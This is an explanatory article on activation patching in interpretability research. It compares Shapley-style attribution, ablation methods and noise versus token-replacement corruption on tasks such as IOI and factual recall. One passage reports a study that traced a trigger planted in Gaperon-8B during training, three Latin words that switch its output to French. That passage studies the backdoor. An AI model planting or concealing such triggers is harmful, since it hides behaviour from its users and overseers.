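When the corrupted prompt changes both inputs of an AND gate from 1 to 0, A and B each get an average credit of 1/2. If A is restored first, it adds 0 because B is still 0, and restoring B then adds 1. In the other order, A adds 1 and B adds 0. If the corrupted prompt changes only A, A gets all the credit, and if it changes only B, B gets it all. The gate and the clean input are the same in all three cases, so the credit differs only because the corrupted prompt does.

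Corrupting one input to the OR gate leaves the output at 1, so there is no difference to divide and every score is zero, even though the gate depends on both components. The normalized patching effect is undefined here because its denominator, the difference between the two runs, is zero.

When both inputs are corrupted, only the Shapley shares sum to the total difference between the runs. The denoising scores sum to 0 for AND and 2 for OR, while the noising scores sum to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves that noising suits AND circuits and denoising suits OR circuits. It also states that both methods recover an ADDER gate, whose output is the sum of its inputs.

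But the Shapley shares are 1/2 and 1/2 for both gates, so they don't distinguish a pair of components that need each other from a pair in which either one is enough. A researcher also needs the denoising and noising scores to see the difference.

### Averaging over many references

Merrick and Taly studied the same dependence in a different setting, where the players are input features such as a loan applicant's income. They define a single-reference game, in which an absent feature takes its value from one particular reference input r. If z(x, r, S) is the input that agrees with x on the features in S and with r on the others, then

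v(S) = f(z(x, r, S)) − f(r)

and the shares sum to f(x) − f(r). Activation patching with one pair of prompts has this form, with components in place of features and x' in place of r.

Many popular methods instead draw the reference from a distribution. Merrick and Taly prove that the resulting shares are the averages of the shares from the single-reference games. One of their examples is a hiring rule that is itself an AND gate: it recommends an applicant only if he is male and a good lifter. Consider an applicant who is both. Suppose that 10% of the reference applicants are neither, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are both. Using the shares from the table above,

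share of "male" = 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

share of "good lifter" = 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45

If the four possible combinations were equally common, each feature would get 0.375. The rule treats the two features identically, so the gap between 0.05 and 0.45 comes entirely from the reference applicants, most of whom are male. An auditor who relied on the first set of shares might conclude that sex hardly affects the rule's output.

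Merrick and Taly therefore argue that whoever wants the explanation must deliberately choose references that fit the question. To explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, one should compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. They also tested a model of loan defaults on an application that it had rejected with a risk score of 0.28. The applicant's credit score, income and debt ratio each got a share of 0.00 when they compared the application with all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 when they compared it with accepted ones only. The total to divide also rose, because the average score was 0.14 for all applications and 0.05 for accepted ones.

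An average can also hide disagreement between the references. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average share of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, because its positive and negative shares mostly canceled out. In more than 60% of the single-reference games, it had the largest share in absolute value. The same can happen when a researcher averages a head's patching scores over many corrupted prompts.

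Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise a more basic objection. Since v(∅) acts as the foil, attribution with an average baseline explains why the output is f(x) rather than the average output. But there may be no input that produces the average output, in which case nobody would have expected it. If half of the corrupted prompts gave a logit difference of 8 and half gave −8, the average would be 0, which would describe a model that favors neither answer, even though the model favored one of them on every prompt. A single corrupted prompt avoids the problem because the model actually produced Y(x').

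Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even with a well-chosen reference. They doubt that averaging over all orders gives a sensible summary, since people find some contrasts more informative than others. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if it is warm and has either of two mutations. If a warm beetle with both mutations is compared with a cold beetle that has neither, the Shapley shares are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Following Lipton, they consider the temperature the better explanation because it is necessary and neither mutation is. A comparison with a cold beetle that has both mutations would give the temperature all the credit, so a narrower contrast removes part of the problem.

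The shares also depend on what counts as a separate player. With an OR gate, A and B get 1/2 each. If B consists of two identical heads that the researcher counts separately, each of the three players gets 1/3, and B's total rises to 2/3. Dividing the difference among heads can therefore give an attention layer a different total than dividing it among whole layers.

### Removing a component instead of corrupting it

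Shapley scores for heads and neurons can be computed without a corrupted prompt. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) switched heads off completely in BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models with 144 heads each. They measured the value of a coalition of heads by the model's accuracy in picking the grammatical sentence from a pair. They sampled random orders for removing heads and stopped following an order once fewer than half of the heads remained. Such scores explain why the model is more accurate with its heads than without them, but not why it favors one answer over another on a particular prompt.

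Fekete and Bjerva made this choice because patching requires a small edit that turns one kind of sentence into another, and many of their 67 grammatical constructions don't allow one. For example, "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and the ungrammatical "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" differ in word order, so their tokens don't line up.

Another option is mean ablation, which uses the average activations as the reference. Li and Janson (2024) report in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that Ghorbani and Zou used it in 2020 to score individual neurons. Mean ablation differs from averaging the shares over many references, because it uses a single artificial one. Suppose an AND gate multiplies its inputs, and half of its references are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). The average output over the references is 1/2, and averaging the single-reference shares gives each input 1/4. But the average input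 is (1/2, 1/2), for which the gate outputs 1/4, a value it never gives on a real input. Using this average as the reference gives each input 3/8.

According to Li and Janson, a replacement value can harm the output by deleting information about the prompt or by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. Zero may be a value that the component never takes, and later layers may respond to it in ways unrelated to the missing information. The choice between zero and a corrupted prompt changes the ranking of components considerably. On the IOI task, Li and Janson compared several methods with patching from prompts that had random names. The rank correlation was 0.590 when they replaced components with zero, 0.825 with the mean and 0.828 with the activation from another randomly chosen prompt.

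*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) used mean activations to evaluate all 1,024 coalitions of ten IOI heads in GPT-2, and reported the range of each head's marginal contributions instead of their average. Head 8.6, an S-Inhibition Head, contributed 0.467 alone, but between 0.320 and 1.815 depending on the state of the other nine. The Name Mover Head 10.0 contributed −0.235 alone and 0.783 in the most favorable combination. A single share for either head would summarize very different effects.

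### Measuring interactions

The parts of a joint effect that single patches miss are called interaction terms. For noising two components A and B,

interaction = joint effect − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

With both inputs corrupted, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the AND gate and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for the OR gate. The Shapley value gives each component its own effect plus half of the interaction, so each gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 for the AND gate and 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 for the OR gate. With more components, every group of two or more has its own interaction term, and the Shapley value divides each term equally within its group.

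MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris estimate interactions by resampling. They replace one input or component with its value on another prompt from a chosen distribution, and average the output over many draws. The interaction of two values is what remains of the output after subtracting the average output and the separate effect of each value. For an AND gate whose four input combinations are equally likely, the output on (1, 1) is 1, the average output is 1/4 and each input's separate effect is 1/4, which leaves an interaction of 1/4.

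They also suggest a check that takes less compute, which is to replace a set of components together and compare the effect with the sum of their individual effects. A difference means the components interact, but a match doesn't rule out interactions, since several may have canceled out. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) makes this comparison for the eleven Name Mover Heads and backups. Disabling them together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, while their individual effects summed to 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the two figures were about equal.

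Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large interaction between the IOI circuit and the heads outside it. They noised heads by replacing their activations with those from prompts that used unrelated names. Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also noised. The heads outside the circuit therefore help the model when the circuit is intact and push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is noised.

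They also measured interactions between particular groups, which scores for single heads can't show. Noising head 10.2 reduced performance by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 once the Name Mover Heads were noised, as expected of a backup head. But noising heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, also classed as backups, had about the same effect either way. Their interaction with the rest of the model is negative, so it must come from somewhere other than the Name Mover Heads.

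### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut described earlier, is only approximate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of changing an activation by δ as

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the response of later layers and not from the patched component's own nonlinearity. When they corrected for the component's own curvature alone, the error exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction.

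Their method calculates the second term for the whole network, using about three times as much compute as a backward pass. The size of this term relative to the first also helps identify unreliable estimates. For large changes, they split the patch into several small steps. With five steps, the correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. The correction brings the estimate closer to the true effect of a single patch, but it doesn't measure the interactions between components.

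Integrated gradients averages the gradient at many points between the corrupted and clean inputs. An AND gate can be written as the product of its two inputs, which here are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. The gradient for each input is 0 at (0, 0), which is its denoising score, and 1 at (1, 1), which is its noising score. The average gradient along the straight line between these points is 1/2, the same as the input's Shapley share.

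For internal activations, however, the usual formula assumes that the activation changes at a constant rate as the input moves. Conductance drops this assumption. Let the input go from x' to x as t goes from 0 to 1, and let a(t) be the activation along the way:

integrated gradients = [a(1) − a(0)] × ∫ (∂Y/∂a) dt

conductance = ∫ (∂Y/∂a) (da/dt) dt

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance preserves the order of additive branches and that integrated gradients does not. Additive branches are parts of a model whose contributions are added together. Preserving their order means a branch with a larger effect when patched always gets a larger score, ignoring sign.

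An invented example shows how integrated gradients can fail. Branch 1 has activation a = t and contributes 0.8a to the output. Branch 2 has activation a = t² and contributes a².

| | True effect | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Branch 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Branch 2 changes slowly at first, when its gradient is small, and quickly later, when its gradient is large. Integrated gradients weights both stages equally, so it ranks branch 2 below branch 1.

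The theorem covers only branches that don't interact, and for those branches denoising, noising and Shapley shares agree. It doesn't show that conductance ranks the inputs of an AND gate correctly. In experiments on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, Wu and colleagues drew new prompts from the same distribution and found that circuits chosen by conductance were at least as stable as those chosen by integrated gradients. The two methods were about equally faithful.

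### Comparing methods on the same prompt pairs

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark supplies fixed pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, so differences in score reflect the methods rather than the corruption. Matryoshka Attribution (Arora et al.) led the benchmark in September 2026 with an average score of 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95. At each training step, the method picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring components, gives the others their corrupted values and adjusts the components' scores to preserve the clean answer, so it learns from components acting together. It also beat exact patching of one component at a time, which suggests that accurate single-component scores aren't enough for choosing a good set.

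The benchmark score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. If the circuits matched the full model's logit difference at every size, the score would be about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many of the selected circuits had a much larger logit difference in favor of the clean answer than the full model did, for instance because they left out components that reduce it. To address this problem, Arora and colleagues add a measure of how often the circuit gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, and their method also does well on it. The scores their method assigns to components only rank them. Adding the same constant to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the scores don't divide Y(x) − Y(x') into shares.

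## How does adding noise to embeddings differ from replacing tokens?

Benchmarks come with corrupted prompts, but researchers studying a new behavior have to create their own. They mainly use either noise corruption, which adds random numbers to the embeddings of key tokens, or token replacement, which swaps those tokens for comparable ones. Researchers can use noise to test how the model behaves when a word is unrecognizable, or replacement to test how it responds to a different word.

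### Adding noise

Meng and colleagues used the same three runs as before, but kept the clean prompt's text in the corrupted run. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added a random vector to the embedding of every token in the subject's name and left the other embeddings unchanged. They then restored clean activations and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. They averaged the results over ten noise samples per prompt.

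The random numbers come from a normal distribution:

noised embedding = embedding + ε, with each coordinate of ε drawn from N(0, ν²) and ν = 3σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of token embeddings, measured over a body of text. Meng and colleagues write the noise distribution as N(0; ν) and describe the noise as three times the standard deviation, which indicates that ν is the standard deviation of the noise, not its variance. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, use the same multiple and write the variance as a square. For the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues set ν to 0.03. If that were the variance, the standard deviation would be 0.17, nearly six times as much noise.

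Noise of this size distorts an embedding heavily but leaves some trace of the original token. If the embedding's coordinates are centered on zero with standard deviation σ, the noise vector is about three times as long as the embedding, and the cosine similarity between the original and the noised embedding is about 1/√(1 + 3²), or 0.32. By comparison, two unrelated random vectors with 1,600 coordinates, the number in a GPT-2 XL embedding, usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

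The effect of noise on the answer varies between prompts. Across the 1,000 facts that Meng and colleagues tested, noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), it reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

### How much noise is enough?

Meng and colleagues tried other kinds of noise. With ν equal to σ instead of 3σ, the answer's probability fell so little that they could hardly detect the effects of individual activations. Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ worked but gave smaller effects, as expected given its standard deviation of only about 1.7σ. Noise with the same mean and covariance as real embeddings also gave smaller but usable effects. When they extended the noise to the token after the subject, the overall pattern hardly changed.

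Meng and colleagues concluded that their results are robust to the form of the noise, as long as there is enough of it. Heimersheim and Nanda emphasize the amount of noise more, warning that with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the correct answer, which leaves nothing for a patch to restore.

Language models can often compensate for damaged input. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) studied prompts with deleted, replaced or misspelled text. Even small attention-only transformers trained only on clean sequences learned to repair such damage, starting at the corrupted positions in early layers. The paper did not test added noise, but a similar process could explain why weak noise fails.

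Researchers also measure σ in different ways, so "three times the standard deviation" can be different amounts of noise. Lu and colleagues calculate σ over the whole embedding matrix, in which a rare token counts as much as a common one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates it separately for each model, using only the embeddings of subject tokens.

Lu and colleagues excluded prompts on which noise lowered the logit difference by less than 0.5. This filter removes cases where the corruption failed, but it also limits the conclusions to facts that the noise disrupts. They used only one draw of noise per prompt, which they list as a limitation because another draw might disrupt the same prompt more or less.

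### Replacing tokens

Token replacement requires more preparation:

1. Identify the tokens that determine the answer.
2. Replace them with comparable words, so that the new prompt is ordinary text with the same number of tokens.
3. Run the model on the new prompt and check that its answer, r', differs from r.
4. Patch activations between the two runs.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens because patching copies an activation from one position to the same position in the other run. Zhang and Nanda pair "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of", which differ in word count but have the same length once GPT-2 splits them into tokens. If one landmark's name were a token longer, every later word would shift by one position, and the researcher might overwrite the state at "in" with the state at "is".

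A comparable word names the same kind of thing, so a landmark replaces a landmark and an athlete replaces an athlete. The model can then process both prompts in the same way and reach different answers. Zhang and Nanda built 145 such pairs from facts that Meng and colleagues had collected. On these prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49.0%.

Both prompts in a pair have a correct answer, so either can serve as the clean one. Zhang and Nanda used every pair in both directions, once to explain "Paris" with the temple prompt as the corrupted one and once to explain "Kyoto" with the tower prompt as the corrupted one. This balances out any peculiarities of either prompt, because each is the clean one once. A noised prompt can't be the clean one because it has no correct answer to explain.

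### What each comparison explains

| | Noise corruption | Token replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted input | The same text with altered embeddings | Different text with ordinary embeddings |
| What differs between the runs | Potentially everything the model reads from the word | What distinguishes one word from the other |
| Second answer r' | None supplied by the method | The correct answer to the second prompt |
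| Question | Why "Paris" rather than what the model says when the landmark's name is unreadable? | Why "Paris" rather than "Rome", the answer for the Colosseum? |

Heimersheim and Nanda classify adding noise, along with zero ablation and mean ablation, as a method that uses a single prompt. They recommend using two prompts so that a researcher can change some features and hold others fixed.

Replacement gives a score of zero to a component that responds equally to any famous landmark. Noise may prevent that component from detecting a landmark, and restoring its clean output could then raise the probability of "Paris". A researcher who wants to find everything the model does with the name may therefore prefer noise. But a high score under noise doesn't show whether the component responds to the Eiffel Tower in particular or to any readable name.

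### Borrowing the second answer

The logit difference compares two answers, but adding noise to a prompt doesn't provide the second one, r'. When the name is unreadable, the model may spread its probability over many cities or favor a different city with each draw of noise. To compare the two corruptions, Zhang and Nanda took r' from the replacement pair. They measured the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", even though nothing in the noised prompt suggests Rome. Lu and colleagues took r' from CounterFact, a dataset by Meng and colleagues that lists a false answer for each fact. For "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", the true answer is "Virginia" and the false answer is "Milan".

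With a borrowed foil, the noised run can't stand in for a run in which the model answered "Rome", so the score may mostly reflect the recovery of "Paris". Results from Lu and colleagues fit this pattern. They studied mixture-of-experts models, in which an MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Restoring one expert's contribution in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the logit difference by an average of 0.463, of which 0.394 came from a rise in the true answer's logit and only 0.069 from a fall in the foil's. The foil's logit would probably fall more with a replacement pair, because the corrupted run would have favored the foil.

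The normalized scores also have different denominators. In the earlier invented example, the logit difference was 5 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt. If adding noise to the Eiffel Tower prompt reduced the difference from 5 to 1, the denominator would be 4 rather than 8. A patch that raised the logit difference by 2 would score 0.5 under noise and 0.25 under replacement.

Researchers can sometimes find a foil in the clean run itself. *Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) studied how irrelevant context misleads Llama-3, Mistral and Pythia models. One of its prompts is "Honda Civic, produced by Honda. The original language of A Secret was". The model answers "Japanese", but without the sentence about Honda it answers "French". Both words are among its top predictions on the full prompt, so the researchers did not need to get a second answer from elsewhere.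 They added noise either to the context or to the subject of the question, then compared how much each restored state raised the log-probability of the two answers. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels the softmax denominator, so this compares logit differences.

### Does noise disturb the mechanism itself?

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise both hides a word and puts the model in an abnormal state. Models never encounter noised embeddings during training, so these inputs are out of distribution, and later layers might respond to them in ways they never respond to real text. A patching score would then partly measure recovery from that state, in addition to the use of the missing information.

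They looked for evidence of this in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They corrupted the second mention of the subject (S2), either by adding noise to its embedding or by replacing it with the other name.

On 500 clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads' attention from the last token to the indirect object (IO), whose name they copy into the answer, averaged 0.58. Replacing tokens preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the two names. Adding noise split the attention between IO (0.26) and the first mention of the subject (S1, 0.21). Zhang and Nanda interpret this split as a sign that noise disrupts the heads' mechanism.

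This result is ambiguous by itself. If S2 is unreadable, the model can't identify which name occurs twice, so even a working mechanism might divide its attention between the two candidates.

Their restoration experiment is harder to explain this way. The S-Inhibition Heads supply the signal that steers the Name Mover Heads away from the subject, so restoring their clean values should bring back the right answer under either corruption. Restoring them gave a normalized logit difference of 1.04 under replacement, where 1 is full recovery, but only 0.49 under noise. The attention of the Name Mover Heads also returned almost to normal under replacement but not under noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise sends additional corrupted information to the Name Mover Heads, which the S-Inhibition Heads cannot correct.

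Head 0.10, a Duplicate Token Head, normally helps the model. But when Zhang and Nanda restored its clean output in the run with noised embeddings, the probability of the right answer fell, so the head appeared harmful. The KL divergence gave the same result, and the logit difference gave the head a smaller negative score. They saw no such effect when they replaced tokens instead.

They point out that this head is in the first layer, where it reads the noised embeddings directly, and that its usual attention pattern largely disappears under noise. That disruption can't fully explain the harm, because the patch replaces the head's disrupted output with its clean one. The harm must come from how later layers respond to that clean output alongside noised activations.

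Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, compared corruption methods in a larger model, Gaperon-8B, and found both agreement and a sharp difference. The model's developers had planted a hidden trigger during training, three Latin words that make it switch from English to French. Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the trigger by replacing its embeddings entirely with noise, which is harsher than adding noise to them. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model then produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags, instead of normal English.

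They repeated their main measurements with the embeddings of random common English words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the trigger. On the same 30 prompts, they restored the residual-stream state at the last token and measured how much of the preference for French returned:

| Restored layer | Noise compared with common words |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1% recovery with noise, 47% with common words |
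| 7, 15 and 31 | Recovery within about 3 percentage points |

Kulumba and colleagues attribute the difference at layer 3 to attention heads in layers 4 to 7, which still have to read the other trigger positions. Under noise, those positions contain nothing coherent, so the heads can't assemble the signal. By layer 7, the heads have done most of this work and the choice of corruption hardly matters. Their main conclusions about the circuit held under both methods, but they recommend checking results against another corruption. Random common words don't form a natural phrase either, so a well-matched replacement might not give the same 47%.

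These experiments show that noise can disrupt normal processing, but they don't show that results based on it are wrong. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative and say they do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated, only that they may be unreliable. Replacing tokens ensures that both original runs are normal, but it doesn't remove the concern completely, because the patched run still combines activations from two inputs.

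### When is noise still useful?

Adding noise doesn't require writing a second prompt or finding a comparable word with the same number of tokens, so researchers can apply it automatically to almost any text. Lu and colleagues, for example, could sample from 21,919 facts without writing an alternative for any of them. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens whenever possible, but accept noise when the tokens can't be aligned or no comparable word exists.

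Long passages are one such case. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a study of how language models evaluate sources, adds noise to the whole text of an analyst's presentation. It would be hard to write another presentation that differs in the right respects and has exactly the same number of tokens. The study averages over 10 draws of noise and restores activations for different parts of the prompt across 64 layers. It also doesn't need a borrowed r', because the model has to give a numerical estimate and the output score is the expected value of that estimate's first digit (the sum of each digit from 0 to 9 times its probability).

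Noise also reduces the problem that kept the probability metric from detecting head 11.10. On the IOI task, noise lowered the average probability of the correct name from 0.48 to 0.13, while replacing tokens lowered it to 0.03, so noise leaves more room to measure negative effects. Switching to the logit difference is still the simpler fix.

In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because it sometimes fails to corrupt the answer. Researchers have continued to use it since then, including in the work on Llama-3, Qwen3 and Gaperon. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* extends it to models that fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one, using 1,209 facts. The paper follows the original procedure, which allows a comparison with ordinary language models, and concludes that masked diffusion models spread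 factual recall across more layers and positions.

### Paired images in place of image noise

The same choice arises in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Earlier patching experiments on one such model, BLIP, added noise to the image embeddings. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced semantic image pairs, a visual counterpart to token replacement. The clean and corrupted images differ in one meaningful property, such as whether the animal lying on grass is a puppy or a goat. The accompanying question offers a correct and an incorrect answer, which serve as r and r'.

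Golovanevsky and colleagues built image pairs from three existing datasets, covering the people, actions and objects in a scene, the states of objects, and facial expressions. The match is less exact than with text, because two photographs can also differ in background, lighting and pose. They argue that these models are robust to such variation. They also tried changing one part of a picture with the image generator Stable Diffusion, such as turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. This keeps more of the scene fixed, but the generator can introduce errors such as extra fingers.

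In both BLIP and LLaVA, another vision-language model, image noise highlighted only the last MLP layers, while image pairs highlighted early and middle ones. Golovanevsky and colleagues consider the image pairs more reliable, partly because earlier research had found middle layers important. But the research they cite includes a study by Meng and colleagues that used noise to find the middle layers, which weakens the argument. Golovanevsky and colleagues also cite Zhang and Nanda as showing that noise can produce illusory results, but Zhang and Nanda make a weaker claim. The agreement between photographs and generated images is better evidence, because the two methods produce corrupted images differently but gave similar patterns across layers.

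## How much do the rankings change between noise and token replacement?

Switching from noise to token replacement can change one attention head in a list of eight, or most of the list, depending on the task and the output metric. Most of the evidence comes from Zhang and Nanda, who scored the same components under both corruptions on five tasks: factual recall, arithmetic, IOI and two others described below. They always patched clean activations into corrupted runs, so all their results concern denoising.

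### MLP layers in factual recall

Meng and colleagues relied on noise when they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on their 145 pairs of factual prompts. They corrupted the subject's name, then restored the MLP outputs at the last token of the name, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 under noise, but that peak hardly stood out under replacement, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. They also tried groups of three and ten layers, and across group sizes the peak was 2 to 5 times as high under noise as under replacement. Noise also gave the more pronounced peak in GPT-2 large.

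Part of this gap may come from the different denominators in the normalized scores. With replacement, the logit difference averaged 6.85 on the clean prompts and −6.85 on the corrupted ones, because each prompt served in both roles. If noise left the logit difference near zero on the corrupted prompts, the denominator would be half as large and the same patch would score twice as high. But rescaling changes every layer's score by the same factor, so it can't explain why the peak stands out from other layers under noise but not under replacement.

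Token replacement cancels whatever the middle MLPs contribute for all landmarks alike, so the peak under noise could still be real even if the peak under replacement is weaker.

The hypothesis that Meng and colleagues proposed concerns token position as well as layer, and here the comparison comes out differently. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last token of the subject's name by the total for its middle tokens:

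| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With either metric, token replacement concentrates more of the effect on the last token than noise does. With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last token. The noise results therefore support the claim about middle layers more strongly than the replacement results do, and the claim about the last token less strongly.

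Li and Janson compared noise with a third corruption in GPT-2 XL, which replaces the embeddings of the subject's name with a constant vector. They trained a separate vector for each patched component so that restoring the component would recover as much of the answer's probability as possible. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the learned constant. They also restored groups of five attention layers at the last token of the prompt. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the best group under noise recovered 20.2%. Groups centered on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

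Noise flattened the pattern here but sharpened it for MLPs. The training favors recovery, which partly explains the high peak. The low scores in the middle layers are harder to explain that way, because the training should have raised them too.

### Arithmetic reverses the order

For arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Each prompt contained two solved problems and a third for the model to complete. The numbers went up to 250 for addition and subtraction and up to 23 for multiplication. They started with 200 prompts and kept those the model answered correctly. They corrupted the two numbers in the last problem, either with noise or by replacing them with other random numbers, and restored one MLP layer at a time at the last token.

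For addition and subtraction, the effect was up to 4 times more concentrated with token replacement than with noise. For multiplication, the two corruptions gave nearly the same result. So noise does not generally exaggerate peaks. Zhang and Nanda describe the influence of the corruption as rather unpredictable.

The reversal may come partly from differences in patching as well as from the change of task. The factual recall experiment patched groups of layers at the end of the subject's name, while the arithmetic experiment patched single layers at the end of the prompt. Either the number of layers or the position could affect how the two corruptions compare.

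### Attention heads on three tasks

For attention heads, Zhang and Nanda applied their detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect to three tasks.

On IOI, they corrupted S2 in 500 prompts for GPT-2 small.

The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 45. Token replacement changes 45 to 01, so almost any ending becomes valid. The logit difference is the sum of the logits for the years above 45 minus the sum for the years below it. The experiment used 300 prompts.

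In the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only model receives a Python function and the start of its documentation, which already describes two of the function's arguments. The model has to predict the name of the third, and does so correctly 56% of the time. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the third argument's name in the function definition and scored every head at every token position, using 200 prompts.

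The table lists the heads detected using the logit difference. A minus sign in parentheses marks a head that lowered the score for the right answer.

| Task | Both corruptions | Replacement only | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9, 10.7 (−), 11.10 (−) | None | 3.0 |
| Greater-than | 7.10, 9.1, 10.4 | 6.9, 8.11 | 0.9, 8.10, 6.1 (−), 8.6 (−), 9.5 (−) |
| Docstring | 0.5, 2.3, 3.0, 3.6 | 0.0, 0.1, 3.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 2.2, 3.7, two early heads at other positions and four negative heads |

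On IOI, the lists differ only by head 3.0, a Duplicate Token Head. One possible reason is that replacing S2 with the indirect object still leaves a repeated name in the prompt. Any signal the head gives for repetition in general would then be the same in both runs and cancel out. When noise makes S2 unreadable, there is no repetition to detect, so restoring the head's clean output brings that signal back. If this is right, noise detects head 3.0 because it creates a different contrast, not because it makes the model malfunction.

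All the IOI heads in the table belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, but they are only some of its 26 heads. Patching with either corruption missed two of the three main Name Mover Heads, 9.6 and 10.0, though it does detect them when other names in the prompt are corrupted.

Of the ten heads in the greater-than lists, three appear under both corruptions. Zhang and Nanda call the lists mostly disjoint, but those three are among only five heads detected with replacement. With probability as the metric, there were three positive heads under replacement and seven under noise, and only 7.10 and 9.1 appeared in both. Head 6.1 lowered the logit difference under noise but raised the probability of a correct year.

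Earlier studies of the greater-than task used more elaborate methods and found heads 6.9, 7.10, 8.11 and 9.1. With the logit difference as the metric, replacement identified all four heads and noise identified only two. Zhang and Nanda see replacement's agreement with the earlier work as a sign that the replacement results are reasonable. But they took the change to 01 from those studies, so some of the agreement may come from using the same corruption.

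On the docstring task, noise produced a longer and less orderly list of heads than token replacement did, but the two corruptions differed mostly on weaker heads. Both identified heads 3.0 and 3.6 at the last position with every metric. These two heads usually had the largest effects, and earlier work had found that they move the argument's name directly to the answer.

### How the metric changes the comparison

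Agreement between the corruptions also depends on the metric. On IOI, the two lists agree most with the logit difference, sharing 7 of 8 heads, compared with 5 of 8 with the KL divergence and 4 of 9 with probability. On the docstring task, they agree least with the logit difference, sharing 4 of 17 detections, compared with 3 of 5 with the KL divergence and 2 of 2 with probability.

Probability causes a problem on IOI because the corruptions reduce it by different amounts. The second column in the next table is the average probability of the indirect object (IO), which is 0.48 on clean prompts. The other columns are calculated for a single prompt with its row's average probability. They give the change in probability when a patch raises or lowers the IO logit by 1 and leaves all other logits unchanged.

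| Input | Probability of IO | Logit raised by 1 | Logit lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2 with added noise | 0.13 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| S2 replaced by IO | 0.03 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| All names replaced | 0.0005 | +0.0009 | −0.0003 |

The same change in the logit shifts the probability about three times as much under noise as when IO replaces S2, and barely shifts it when unrelated names replace all the names.

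This metric missed head 11.10 when IO replaced S2 because a probability can't fall below zero, even though restoring the head removed almost three quarters of the remaining probability. It did detect the head under noise.

With all the names replaced, no head could lower the average probability by more than 0.0005. Probability then failed to identify either Negative Name Mover Head (10.7 or 11.10), while the logit difference identified both. This limit explains why 11.10 is missing from one of the probability lists, but not why noise with the probability metric missed the helpful heads 8.10 and 9.9.

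A low starting probability can also exaggerate helpful effects. For arithmetic, Zhang and Nanda tried a measure that Stolfo and colleagues had designed, which averages two relative changes:

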